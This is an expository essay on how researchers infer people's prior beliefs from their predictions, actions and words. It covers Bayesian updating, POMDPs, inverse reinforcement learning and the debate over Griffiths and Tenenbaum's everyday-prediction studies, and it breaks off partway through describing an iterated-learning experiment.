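# Inferring people's prior beliefs from their judgements, actions and words

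## Beliefs, priors and choices: what is observed and what must be inferred

Psychology, economics and machine learning share the problem of working out what people believe from what they do. Researchers can record people's predictions, choices and words, but not the probabilities behind them, so they have to infer those probabilities using a model of how beliefs lead to behaviour. Working out what people value also requires inferring their beliefs, because the same action can express quite different wishes depending on what the person thought would happen.

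Suppose a person walks to a grocery shop that closed down last week, tries the door and walks home. An observer who assumes that the person's beliefs are correct has to explain why someone would visit a shop they know is closed, and may conclude that the person likes visiting closed shops. An observer who allows for a false belief concludes that the person wanted groceries and did not know the shop had closed. From the same behaviour, the first observer predicts visits to other closed shops, while the second predicts a trip to the supermarket.

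A machine that learns human values from behaviour can mistake what people want if it is wrong about what they believe. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. A program that assumed this person had full knowledge would infer that they like something else, such as walks, and miss that they wanted a drink. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe in the drug, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Until the observer settles what the person believed, they can infer little about what the person wanted.

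People seem to make this allowance for one another without prompting. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed 40 people a character's route across a simple map of places to eat. The route was roundabout and ended at a vegetarian cafe, and the Noodle Shop on the map was closed. The researchers told the subjects nothing about what the character liked or knew, and asked them to explain his route in their own words. Explanations based on false beliefs (he thought the Noodle Shop was open) or simple preferences did better than the subtler one that he was avoiding a doughnut shop because he knew it would tempt him. The character was only a line on a map, so he had no real beliefs to check these answers against. The result is evidence about how observers reason, and indicates that they consider belief and desire together.

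### Bayes' rule

To do the same thing formally, an observer needs an account of how a person's beliefs change. The usual choice is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probabilities a person gives to the possible values of an unknown before seeing the evidence at hand. It combines the prior with a likelihood, which is how probable the observed evidence would be if a given value of the unknown were the true one. The result is the posterior, the person's probabilities after the evidence:

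posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": multiply, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the walker starts 90% sure that the shop is open, and sees from the corner that its windows are dark. The walker thinks an open shop has dark windows 10% of the time and a closed one 80% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "open" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "closed". After rescaling, the walker is about 53% sure that the shop is open, and might well keep walking. A neighbour who had heard a rumour and started at 50% would drop to 11% after seeing the same windows.

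This arithmetic is reversible, which makes it possible to recover a prior. Dark windows divide the walker's odds on "open" by eight, from 9 to 1 down to about 1.13 to 1. An observer who hears the walker say "53%" and knows the factor of eight can multiply the odds by eight to recover the original 90%. But the answer depends on the assumed likelihood. If the observer wrongly thinks the walker treats dark windows as only twice as likely in a closed shop as in an open one, the same "53%" yields a prior of 69%.

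People do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. Experiments in the 1960s found that people revise their probabilities more slowly than the rule prescribes, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people could be led to neglect their starting probabilities in favour of new evidence. The rule is best treated as a modelling assumption that may hold well for some tasks and badly for others.

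### From beliefs to choices

The walker's actions depend on beliefs through expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by the probabilities the walker gives them. A reward is the number a model assigns to how much a person values an outcome or action. Psychologists call it "desire" and economists call it "utility". If getting the groceries has a reward of 10, the walk has a reward of −2 and staying at home has a reward of 0, then a walker who gives probability p to the shop being open has an expected reward of 10p − 2 for going. This is 7 for someone who is 90% sure the shop is open and −2 for someone who knows it is shut.

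People do not always take the better option, so most models add some randomness. The standard device is the softmax choice rule, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β controls how random the choice is. At β = 0 the person picks entirely at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect maximisation. A walker who knows that the shop is shut still sets out about 2% of the time with β = 2, and 27% of the time with β = 0.5. Economists tend to attribute the randomness to passing preferences that the observer cannot see, rather than to error. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, that the same formula follows if people have such preferences and always choose what is best for them.

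On either reading, β is a poor substitute for a model of belief, because it treats errors as random, while a person with a false belief makes the same mistake every time until something corrects the belief. Evans and colleagues warn that an observer who treats systematic mistakes as noise may conclude that a person does not want an option they keep failing to choose.

### Decisions over time, with and without hidden facts

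A trip to the shop is really a series of steps, each of which changes what the person can do next. The basic model of such a series is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state;
- usually a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

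The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + δ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and choosing well from there on. The softmax rule takes these Q-values as its inputs.

In an MDP, the agent may be unsure what its actions will lead to, but it always knows its current state. "Shop open" and "shop closed" are different states, so an MDP walker knows which one holds. The model cannot represent a mistaken belief about the shop, so it can explain the walk only by an odd reward or by noise.

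A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, supplies the missing place. The agent no longer sees the state. It receives observations, such as dark windows, and an observation function O gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state. In place of the true state the agent acts on a belief state b, a probability for every state the world might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the update that follows action a and observation o:

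b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

This is Bayes' rule again. The sum, now over the possible previous states s, is the prior, which describes where the agent expects to be after acting but before it looks. O is the likelihood.

In one example of belief updating, an agent is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. If a move would take it off the end of the row, it stays put. At the start it thinks each of the three plain squares is equally likely. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. If it had started in the second square, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point becomes less likely, and its beliefs over the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the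 goal, they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent has inferred that it is probably in the fourth square from its own actions and from not seeing the goal.

The belief state holds everything in the agent's past that bears on the present state, and the agent can compute it from its initial belief and its record of actions and observations. An observer who knows what a person has done and seen, and who trusts the update rule, therefore only has to infer the initial belief. A POMDP agent scores an action by averaging its reward over the belief state, as the walker does with 10p − 2. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this can look like rewarding the agent for merely believing that things are good, but reply that the average is the true expected reward because the agent's model of the world is correct. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot whose designer supplies the model, but it is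 in question for a person such as the walker, who expected 7 and got −2.

### Running the model backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a person's reward from their behaviour, given a model of how rewards lead to actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The person, animal or simulated agent who supplies the behaviour is called the demonstrator. In the Bayesian version, the observer puts a prior on possible rewards, uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule.

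An observer can use the walk to infer what the walker wants. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% probability that the walker loves locked doors, valuing the outing at 6 and groceries at nothing, and a 95% probability that the walker is an ordinary shopper with the rewards above. β is still 2. If the observer assumes the walker knows the shop is shut, an ordinary shopper would set out only 2% of the time and a door-lover almost always, so the probability of a door-lover rises from 5% to 75%. If the observer instead assumes the walker was 90% sure the shop would be open, both kinds of person would almost certainly go, so the walk doesn't help tell them apart and the probability stays at 5%. The two calculations differ only in the belief the observer attributes to the walker.

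The first observer assumes that people's subjective probabilities match the real ones, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption that makes inference tractable, because researchers can then estimate the probabilities from data on what happened and treat people's beliefs as known.

The same method can infer beliefs when the rewards are known. Suppose the observer knows that the walker is an ordinary shopper, and gives a 30% chance that the walker is 90% sure the shop is open and a 70% chance that the walker knows it is shut. The walk is nearly certain if the walker holds the first belief and has a 2% chance if the walker holds the second, so the observer ends up 96% confident that the walker had not heard that the shop was shut. An observer who knows neither the beliefs nor the rewards can try to infer both at once. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum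 (2011) did this in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* by inverting a POMDP, though different pairs of beliefs and rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well.

Methods for recovering beliefs differ a great deal in their details, but they have a common form. The researcher assumes a rule by which beliefs produce a response, and then searches for the beliefs that make the observed responses probable:

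P(beliefs | responses) ∝ P(responses | beliefs) × P(beliefs)

The response might be a guess at a number, a step along a path or a sentence. Some researchers compute the whole posterior, and others look for the single best-fitting set of beliefs. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the same approach to infer a simulated agent's goals and beliefs from its actions.

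The walker and the observer both hold priors in the technical sense, but the walker's 90% is about the shop and the observer's 30% is about the walker. A method for inferring the walker's prior has to start from some version of the observer's.

Some kinds of response reveal more than others. The walk makes sense for any p above 0.2, so an observer can infer that p was probably higher than that but can hardly tell 50% from 90%. An honestly stated probability can identify p precisely. Partly because a single action can leave such a wide range of beliefs possible, researchers who study actions usually want many of them, in varied situations.

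### Three different things to recover

"What the person believed" can mean several things, and the walker could have been wrong in more than one way.

The error so far is about a hidden state of the present situation, namely whether this shop is open this afternoon. Such a belief can change from one moment to the next. The walker became less confident that the shop was open after seeing the dark windows, and nearly certain that it was closed after finding the door locked. In a POMDP, this belief is the belief state b.

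If the walker comes back the next morning, ignorance of the closure no longer explains the visit. A likelier explanation is that the walker expects closures to be short, perhaps a day for stocktaking. This expectation is a prior over a quantity, the length of a closure. It applies to shop closures in general, so the walker held it before this shop shut and will still hold it, perhaps slightly revised, when the next one does. People hold similar priors about how much films take at the box office or how long poems are, and their predictions from partial information can reveal these priors.

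Finally, suppose the shop is open, but the walker stands outside pulling a door that opens inwards. Nothing is hidden from the walker, but the walker's internal model is wrong. This model is the set of beliefs about how actions change the world, and the walker plans with it instead of the true transition function T. This kind of mistake can occur even in an ordinary MDP, where no facts are hidden, and the walker will repeat it at every door of the same type.

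Researchers have had some success inferring people's internal models when the reward is clear. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who must have some idea of how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. A server presumably wants to win, so the researchers could set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and, with some restrictions on the form of those beliefs, estimate what the servers believed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions similar work in which researchers gave people tasks with known rewards and inferred their beliefs about how the task worked.

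## Recovering a prior from single predictions

Someone who hears that a shop has been shut for three days can usually guess how long the closure will last. Those three days provide very little evidence, so the guess mostly reflects the person's prior over closure lengths, and a researcher can try to infer that prior from the guess.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, set out a procedure that needs only one number from each person:

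1. Choose a quantity whose total varies from case to case, such as the amount a film takes at the box office.
2. Tell a person how much of it has accumulated so far. Call this partial amount t.
3. Ask the person to predict the total.
4. Assume a likelihood. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that t is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total. If the total is x, the likelihood is 1/x when x is at least t, and zero otherwise.
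5. Assume a rule for answering. Here the person works out the posterior over possible totals and reports its median, the value that the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.
6. For each candidate prior, calculate the prediction function, which is the curve that gives the predicted total for each partial amount. The best candidate is the prior whose curve lies closest to people's answers.

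The likelihood in step 4 favours smaller totals. A film that will earn $50 million in total is twice as likely to be at $40 million when you hear about it as one that will earn $100 million, because the possible values of t are spread evenly over a range half as large.

### Three priors and their prediction functions

Multiplying a prior p(x) by this likelihood gives a posterior proportional to p(x)/x for totals x above t. The prediction m is the point with half of the posterior above it. For a given t, m depends only on the shape of the prior.

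A power-law prior is proportional to x^(−γ). Most totals are small and a few are enormous, and a larger γ makes the enormous ones rarer. Film takings roughly follow this pattern. Dividing by x raises the exponent by one, so the posterior is proportional to x^(−γ−1). Integrating it from m upwards, and dividing by the same integral from t upwards, gives the probability that the total exceeds m:

P(total > m) = (t/m)^γ

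Setting this to one half and solving for m gives

prediction = 2^(1/γ) × t

A person with a power-law prior predicts a total by multiplying the amount so far by a constant. For the power law that best fits real film takings, Griffiths and Tenenbaum put this multiplier at about 1.5. A film that has made $40 million should therefore make about $60 million in total, and one that has made $6 million should make about $9 million. The multiplier equals 2^(1/γ), so γ = ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.71.

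An Erlang prior is proportional to x × exp(−x/b). It rises from zero to a peak at b and then falls away exponentially. The lengths of pharaohs' reigns look like this. Dividing by x leaves only the exponential, so the probability that the total exceeds m is exp(−(m − t)/b), and the median is

prediction = t + b ln 2

This time the person adds a constant to the years already ruled. With b = 9.34, the value that fits the historical record, the constant is about 6.5 years, so the person should predict a total reign of about 17 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11. With b = 17.9, the constant is about 12.4 years and the prediction is about 23.

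A Gaussian prior has no such formula, so finding the median requires numerical integration. Men's life spans, excluding infant deaths, are roughly Gaussian with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With this prior, the predicted life span is about 71 for a man of 18, 72 for a man of 39, 85 for a man of 75 and 101 for a man of 96. The prediction barely changes at young ages, because learning that a man has reached 39 rules out very little. At older ages it rises and gets closer to the man's current age, but always stays above it.

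These shapes differ enough that we can tell them apart with a few questions. Anyone who applied the film rule to human lifespans would expect a 10-year-old to die at 15 and a 75-year-old to die at 112.

Even so, a prediction function doesn't determine a unique prior. Suppose someone multiplies by 1.5 at every value of t. Then half of the posterior weight above $40 million must lie above $60 million, and half of that above $90 million. The weight between $40 million and $60 million can be spread in any way, so long as the same pattern repeats, scaled up, between $60 million and $90 million. Many bumpy priors would therefore give exactly the same answers as the smooth power law. Researchers get round this by assuming a family of shapes and estimating only its parameters.

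### What 350 undergraduates predicted

Griffiths and Tenenbaum questioned two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142. They asked each group about five quantities, and marriages were among the five for both groups. Each student made one prediction per quantity, based on one of five values of t chosen at random, and was told to use intuition rather than calculation. For poems, students predicted the total length from the line number of a friend's favourite line, such as line 5.

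The researchers collected the real distributions from public websites, including data on 5,302 films, 1,000 poems, 619 cakes and 126 pharaohs. They then compared the students' median answer at each value of t with the Bayesian prediction.

| Quantity | Shape of the real distribution | Values of t | Answers analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans | Gaussian | 18, 39, 61, 83, 96 years | 197 | Matched |
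| Film running times | Gaussian | 30, 60, 80, 95, 110 minutes | 136 | Matched |
| Film takings | Power law | $1, 6, 10, 40, 100 million | 174 | Matched |
| Poem lengths | Power law | 2, 5, 12, 32, 67 lines | 197 | Matched |
| Terms in the US House | Erlang | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 years | 130 | Matched |
| Cake baking times | Irregular | 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 minutes | 126 | Close |
| Pharaohs' reigns | Erlang | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 years | 191 | Right shape, too high |
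| Time on hold by telephone | Disputed | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 minutes | 158 | Prior fitted to answers |
| Marriages | Not used | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 years | None | Unusable |

The analysis excluded marriages because 52% of the students said that a marriage would last "forever", which left no usable median. The 52% is close to the share of marriages that do not end in divorce. Baking times for cakes follow no simple curve, yet the students' answers still came close to the predictions from the real distribution.

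For the five quantities marked "matched", Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe people's answers as indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and they adjusted no parameters. The answers are also evidence against people using an all-purpose prior proportional to 1/x, which some statisticians recommend when nothing is known about a quantity. This prior is a power law with γ = 1, so the predicted total is always twice the observed value, and a man of 96 would be expected to live to 192. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also saw the results as evidence against Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people neglect priors.

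### Which priors the study recovered

Most of this work tests a prior without recovering one. For films, poems, life spans, politicians and cakes, the researchers already had the real distribution and tested whether it predicted the students' answers. A match makes it plausible that the students' expectations resembled it, but as Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish point out in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009), the students' own prior remained unobserved. The 2006 study infers a prior only for the waiting times and in a follow-up on the pharaohs.

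The true distribution of waiting times was unknown. Traditional queueing models gave it an exponential tail, while some newer analyses supported a power law. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore fitted all three types of prediction function to the students' median predictions, choosing the parameters that minimised the squared error. A power law with γ = 2.43 fitted best. This corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.33, so the longer callers have been on hold, the longer they expect to keep waiting. A caller who has been on hold for 3 minutes expects a total of 4, and one who has been on hold for 23 minutes expects about 31.

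Griffiths and Tenenbaum add that this agrees with the newer analyses of queues, provided people's predictions are near-optimal. I put little weight on that inference, which uses people's beliefs as evidence about the world.

Students' predictions of pharaohs' reigns had the right shape but ran too high, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned. The median answer was 30 years. The median of an Erlang distribution is about 1.68 times its parameter b, so 30 years corresponds to b = 17.9, whereas the historical b of 9.34 corresponds to about 16 years. With b = 17.9, the prediction function came close to the original predictions. This method is better than the one used for waiting times because the prior came from a direct question, an approach with its own literature, and the predictions then served as an independent check. For waiting times, the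 same five medians were used to select the shape, set the parameter and judge the fit.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy. The students may have started from the reigns of modern monarchs, which end for similar reasons, and then adjusted too little for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians.

### How the likelihood changes the answer

In the example of the dark windows, an observer who assumed the wrong likelihood recovered the wrong prior. The same thing can happen here. Suppose that people ignore how t came about and use only the fact that the total must exceed it. The likelihood is then the same for every total above t, and the posterior is proportional to x^(−γ) instead of x^(−γ−1). The prediction becomes

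prediction = 2^(1/(γ−1)) × t

and a multiplier of 1.5 now implies γ of about 2.71 instead of 1.71. The two values describe very different beliefs about films. Among films that take at least $10 million, a person with γ = 1.71 thinks that about one in five will reach $100 million. A person with γ = 2.71 thinks that about one in fifty will. Both give the same answer to every question in the experiment.

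More generally, if the likelihood is proportional to 1/x^a, the multiplier depends only on the sum γ + a. A multiplier of 1.5 fixes that sum at 2.71 and leaves the split between prior and likelihood open:

| What the person assumes about t | Likelihood | γ implied by a multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the total exceeds it | Constant | 2.71 |
| It is equally likely to fall anywhere up to the total | 1/x | 1.71 |
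| It tends to fall late, on average three-quarters of the way to the total | 1/x³ | −0.29 |

The last value is absurd, since it would make bigger takings more common than smaller ones, with no upper limit. Someone who multiplies by 1.5 presumably doesn't believe that about films, but we can rule the value out only by using common sense about the prior.

The pharaoh result is open to the same doubt. If the students used only the fact that the reign exceeded 11 years, a prediction of 23 years would imply b of about 10.9, which is close to the historical 9.34. On that reading, they knew roughly how long pharaohs ruled, and their predictions were too high because of how they treated t. The follow-up counts against this reading, because a question about the typical reign doesn't involve t.

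### The charge of selective tasks and models

Marcus and Davis argue in *Still searching for principles* (2015) that choices of this kind undermine the claim that people's predictions are optimal. They first made the case in 2013, using the poems and films as examples. In an online collection of favourite passages of poetry, readers mostly picked first or last lines, and picked last lines about twice as often as first ones, so a favourite line is not equally likely to fall anywhere in a poem. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* made $158 million of its $533 million in its first three days, so nobody ever heard that its total so far was $10 million.

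If most of the films showing at any moment have already earned most of their total, an ideal forecaster should multiply by less than 1.5. With γ = 1.71 and the 1/x³ likelihood from the table, the right multiplier is about 1.2, so the film at $40 million should earn about $48 million in total. In that case, students who said $60 million overestimated. Their agreement with the 2006 model could still mean that they had an accurate prior and made the same simplifying assumption as the researchers, or that two errors cancelled out.

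Marcus and Davis also objected to how the results were plotted. The published charts show the predicted total, but people who are given the fifth line of a poem already know that it has at least five lines. The difficult part is predicting how many lines remain, and when only the remainder is plotted, the students' answers for poems are visibly further from the model's predictions.

Marcus and Davis's complaint about the answering rule matters just as much for recovering priors. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that people report the median, while other Bayesian models of thought have people choose the most probable answer, or pick answers at random in proportion to their probability. Marcus and Davis find no principle for deciding which rule applies where. The choice has large effects when a prior has a long tail. For the film that has earned $40 million so far, with γ = 1.71, the posterior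 median is $60 million, the mean is about $96 million, and the most probable total is $40 million. If people predict a total 1.5 times the earnings so far, the implied γ is 1.71 if they are reporting the median and 3 if they are reporting the mean.

A broader criticism concerns which tasks researchers publish. People extrapolate film takings well, but irrelevant numbers sway their estimates, and they badly underestimate exponential growth. If researchers mostly publish the tasks where a Bayesian model fits, readers will think the mind is more Bayesian than it is. This is a serious problem for general claims about human rationality. It matters less for inferring what people believe about films, but success with films doesn't guarantee success with other quantities.

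Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) defended the Bayesian approach in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, a reply to a critique by Bowers and Davis. They say that Bayesian modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal, and usually want to explain behaviour by identifying the problem it solves. They treat the 2006 study as a rare exception, and agree that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints on the model. They defend the study on the grounds that its priors came from real data, so the researchers were not free to choose whichever ones fitted. That answers the worry about priors, but the researchers had no such data for the likelihood or the answering rule.

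Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied to Marcus and Davis in *Relevant and Robust*. Marcus and Davis accept that the reply showed one line of work, on how speakers choose their words, to have used the softmax rule more consistently than they had acknowledged. Goodman, Frank and colleagues also wrote that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", meaning that a model can be optimal relative to its assumptions without being the only such model. Marcus and Davis think this sidesteps the problem. They seem to be right when the aim is to recover a prior, because if several sets of assumptions each have a different optimal answer, the researcher still has to find out which set people use.

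### Accurate crowds of poorly informed people

These arguments all rely on the median answer as a guide to what an individual student believes. But a group can be accurate even when its members know very little. In 1906 Francis Galton collected visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) gave their paper the same main title as the 2006 study, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, and added the question "The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?" They asked how little each student would need to know in order to produce the published medians. Their simulated student remembers k instances of a quantity, drawn at random from the real distribution, and follows a simple rule:

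- discard any instance smaller than t;
- answer with the smallest instance that is left;
- if none is left, answer with t plus a fixed percentage, which they set at 30%.

Suppose a student remembers two poems, one of 5 lines and one of 12. The student predicts that a poem has 5 lines if told that someone's favourite line is line 2, 12 lines if it is line 7, and about 42 lines if it is line 32. The student makes these predictions without having a probability distribution or doing any Bayesian arithmetic.

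With k = 2 and as many simulated students as real ones, the rule's medians were closer to the human medians than the Bayesian predictions were for six of the eight quantities. For cakes, the rule's error was 0.15 and the Bayesian model's was 0.38, relative to the spread of the human medians. The rule did worse on pharaohs and life spans. Its life-span error came almost entirely from the question about a 96-year-old, where the simulated students' memories rarely included anyone older, so their guesses were about 125. When Mozer and colleagues cut the percentage from 30 to 3 for life spans alone, the rule beat the Bayesian model there too. That change relies on knowledge of human ageing that isn't part of the rule, so the life-span result is weaker support for the rule than the others.

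If students each rely on two memories, their answers should differ a great deal. Mozer and colleagues did not have the individual answers, so they compared how much the human and simulated medians would vary if someone repeated the experiment. The human medians varied at least as much, so this check gave no reason to reject the two-memory rule.

This objection does not challenge the 2006 finding that the group as a whole has accurate information about films and poems, because the simulated memories come from the real distribution. But it no longer follows that each student has that information. If the objection is right, a value of γ or b fitted to the medians describes the pooled memories of a hundred or more people, and may not describe any one person.

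A Bayesian could reply that remembering examples is how the mind approximates Bayesian inference. Griffiths and colleagues describe work in which stored examples act as samples from the prior and their similarity to the new case acts as the likelihood. They compare a Bayesian model to the theory of aerodynamics, which explains why wings work without describing a bird's muscles. Mozer and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They write that they would have considered their account similar to the Bayesian one if the data had required 20 memories per person, but that two memories are too few to count as knowing a distribution.

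One prediction per quantity from each person cannot settle this. In *Predicting the Future as Bayesian Inference*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2011) ran five more experiments on the effects of prior knowledge and of several observations instead of one. They concluded that the results ruled out some simple heuristics. Lewandowsky and colleagues questioned individuals repeatedly about the same kinds of quantity, using each answer to generate the next question, and rejected the model in which people rely on only a few memories.

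### Estimating priors without assuming that they are accurate

Learning what people believe does not require assuming that their beliefs match the world. Tauber and Steyvers (2013), in *Inferring Subjective Prior Knowledge*, dropped that assumption and estimated the priors from people's answers. They asked 25 undergraduates seven of the 2006 questions, leaving out the ones about cakes and marriages, and each student saw all five values of t.

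The method applies Bayes' rule twice. In the inner model, a student has a Gaussian, Erlang or power-law prior with unknown parameters, sees t, and forms a posterior over the total. In the outer model, the researchers start with equal probabilities on the three shapes and broad priors on the parameters, then update both according to how well each combination of shape and parameters predicts the students' answers.

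Tauber and Steyvers also changed the answering rule. They assumed that each answer is a random draw from the student's posterior, largely because this made the calculation easier. Many priors are consistent with the medians alone, but if answers are draws from the posterior, their whole spread gives information about the prior's shape. However, Tauber and Steyvers pooled the students' answers. If one student is sure that a film will make $50 million and another is sure that it will make $90 million, the pooled data look like answers from one unsure person. Mozer and colleagues' worry about crowds therefore applies here too.

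For every quantity, the analysis assigned all the probability to one shape. For the six quantities with real distributions to compare, the estimated priors had much the same form as the real ones. The priors for life spans, film running times and pharaohs' reigns were shifted somewhat too high, and some students overestimated film takings and politicians' terms. The life-span prior also missed infant deaths, because the youngest man in the questions was 18 and answers to these questions carry no information about the part of a prior below the smallest t.

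For waiting times, Tauber and Steyvers found an Erlang prior where the 2006 study had found a power law. Callers with an Erlang prior expect the same further wait however long they have already been on hold, whereas callers with a power-law prior expect it to grow. Tauber and Steyvers could not tell whether the disagreement came from the change of method or from the different students. The power law was the only prior that the 2006 study recovered from predictions alone, and because the next attempt did not reproduce it, the prior's shape remains unsettled.

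In an eighth question, Tauber and Steyvers asked the students to imagine meeting a man in 2075, after great advances in medicine, and to predict how long he would live. The 2006 method could not be used here because it requires a real distribution, and none exists for this question. Their approach could still estimate a prior, which had the same general form as the one for present-day life spans, with an average of 105 years.

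Tauber and Steyvers later developed the idea with Navarro and Perfors into a general proposal, which Michael Frank discusses in *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015). They suggest dropping the claim that people are optimal and keeping Bayesian models to describe how people think. Their models have more adjustable parameters, some of which would be suboptimal for the task, and the fitted values can show, for example, how heavily people weigh new observations or how they think the examples were chosen. Frank, who co-wrote the reply to Marcus and Davis, welcomes the proposal and had argued for something similar.

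Frank also compares three sets of answers to the 2006 questions: the original, the one that Tauber and colleagues collected, and one from a replication class. They agree closely, even in their numerical values, so the argument is over what the answers mean. The extra parameters make that harder to settle in one respect, because once the likelihood can vary along with the prior, the film multiplier of 1.5 fits γ = 1.71 and γ = 2.71 equally well. Asking more students the same question would not help. A researcher would need a different kind of question, like the one Griffiths and Tenenbaum used for the pharaohs.

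## Sampling a prior by chaining judgements

A researcher can also ask the film question repeatedly, using each answer to set the next question. Suppose a student hears that a film has taken $40 million so far and predicts a total of $60 million. A computer picks a random amount between zero and $60 million, say $22 million, and asks about another film that has taken that much so far. The student says $50 million, the computer picks an amount between zero and $50 million, and so on. After enough rounds the original $40 million stops mattering and, under certain conditions, the later answers are a random sample from the student's prior over film takings. The researcher can plot these answers to see the shape of the prior, without assuming beforehand that it is a power law.

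Psychologists call this procedure iterated learning. They took the idea from research on how languages change as each generation learns from what the last one said. It works like this:

1. Show a person some evidence and record the answer.
2. Treat the answer as the truth and generate new evidence from it, using the likelihood.
3. Show the new evidence to the same person, or to the next person in line, and record the answer.
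4. Repeat, discard the early rounds and keep the rest as the sample.

### Why the chain settles on the prior

The main condition is that each answer is a random draw from the person's posterior, so if they consider a total 10% likely, they give it as their answer 10% of the time. Tauber and Steyvers assumed this too, but here the whole method depends on it.

Suppose the student's last answer, x, happens to be a draw from the prior p(x). The computer draws t from the likelihood p(t | x). The student then forgets x and draws a new total x′ from the posterior p(x′ | t). Averaging over every x and t that could have come up gives

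P(next answer = x′) = Σ p(x′ | t) [Σ p(t | x) p(x)] = Σ p(x′ | t) p(t) = p(x′)

The inner sum is over x and the outer sum is over t. Once the answers follow the prior, they continue to follow it. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It draws from the joint distribution of two linked quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the other. Here the computer redraws t and the person redraws x. Griffiths and Kalish proved that under mild conditions the chain approaches the prior whatever evidence it starts from, and Lewandowsky and colleagues based their experiment on this result.

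To see how the chain moves, suppose the walker thinks that 80% of closed shops are shut for the day and 20% are shut for good. A shop shut for the day has a note on the door 70% of the time, and a shop shut for good has one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the walker should be 90% sure that a shop is shut for the day if it has a note and 63% sure if it doesn't.

If the walker's last answer was "for the day", the next door has a note with probability 0.7, so the chance of the same answer is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.63, or about 0.82. If the last answer was "for good", the chance of switching to "for the day" is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63, or about 0.71. A chain that starts from "for good" therefore has a 71% chance of "for the day" after one round, 79% after two and 80% after three. It then stays at 80%, which is the prior.

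Each round multiplies the distance from the prior by 0.82 − 0.71, or 0.11. The distance shrinks quickly because the evidence is weak, so the walker's answers depend heavily on the prior. If shops shut for the day had notes 99% of the time and the others 1%, each answer would nearly always repeat the last one, and the distance would shrink by only about 6% a round.

### What goes wrong when people answer differently

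If the walker always gives the most probable answer, they will say "for the day" every time, because both 90% and 63% favour it, and the chain will go to 100%. A researcher who took this for a prior would conclude that the walker thinks shops never close for good. Any prior above 70% would produce the same chain. With a prior between 30% and 70%, this walker would follow the note, and the chain would settle at 50%.

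Milder departures also distort the result. If a person picks each answer in proportion to the square of its posterior probability, which is somewhat more decisive than the method assumes, the chain settles at about 91% instead of 80%.

The researcher also has to generate evidence the way the person thinks it arises. In the film chain, the computer picks t uniformly between zero and the last answer. If the student ignores how t was chosen and uses only the fact that the total exceeds it, the chain settles on a distribution proportional to x × p(x). For a power-law prior this lowers the exponent by one, so a student whose prior has γ = 2.71 produces a chain with γ = 1.71. The researcher therefore can't distinguish these two priors by chaining the questions, just as they couldn't from single predictions.

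### Experiments with people

In 2007, before their work on everyday quantities, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the method on a task where people's preferences were already known. They asked 288 undergraduates to learn how the width of one bar on a screen related to the height of another. Each student saw 50 examples with feedback, then predicted heights for 50 widths without feedback, and those predictions became the next student's examples. The students didn't know they were part of a chain. Each chain had nine students, and there were eight chains for each of four starting relationships, which were a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs.

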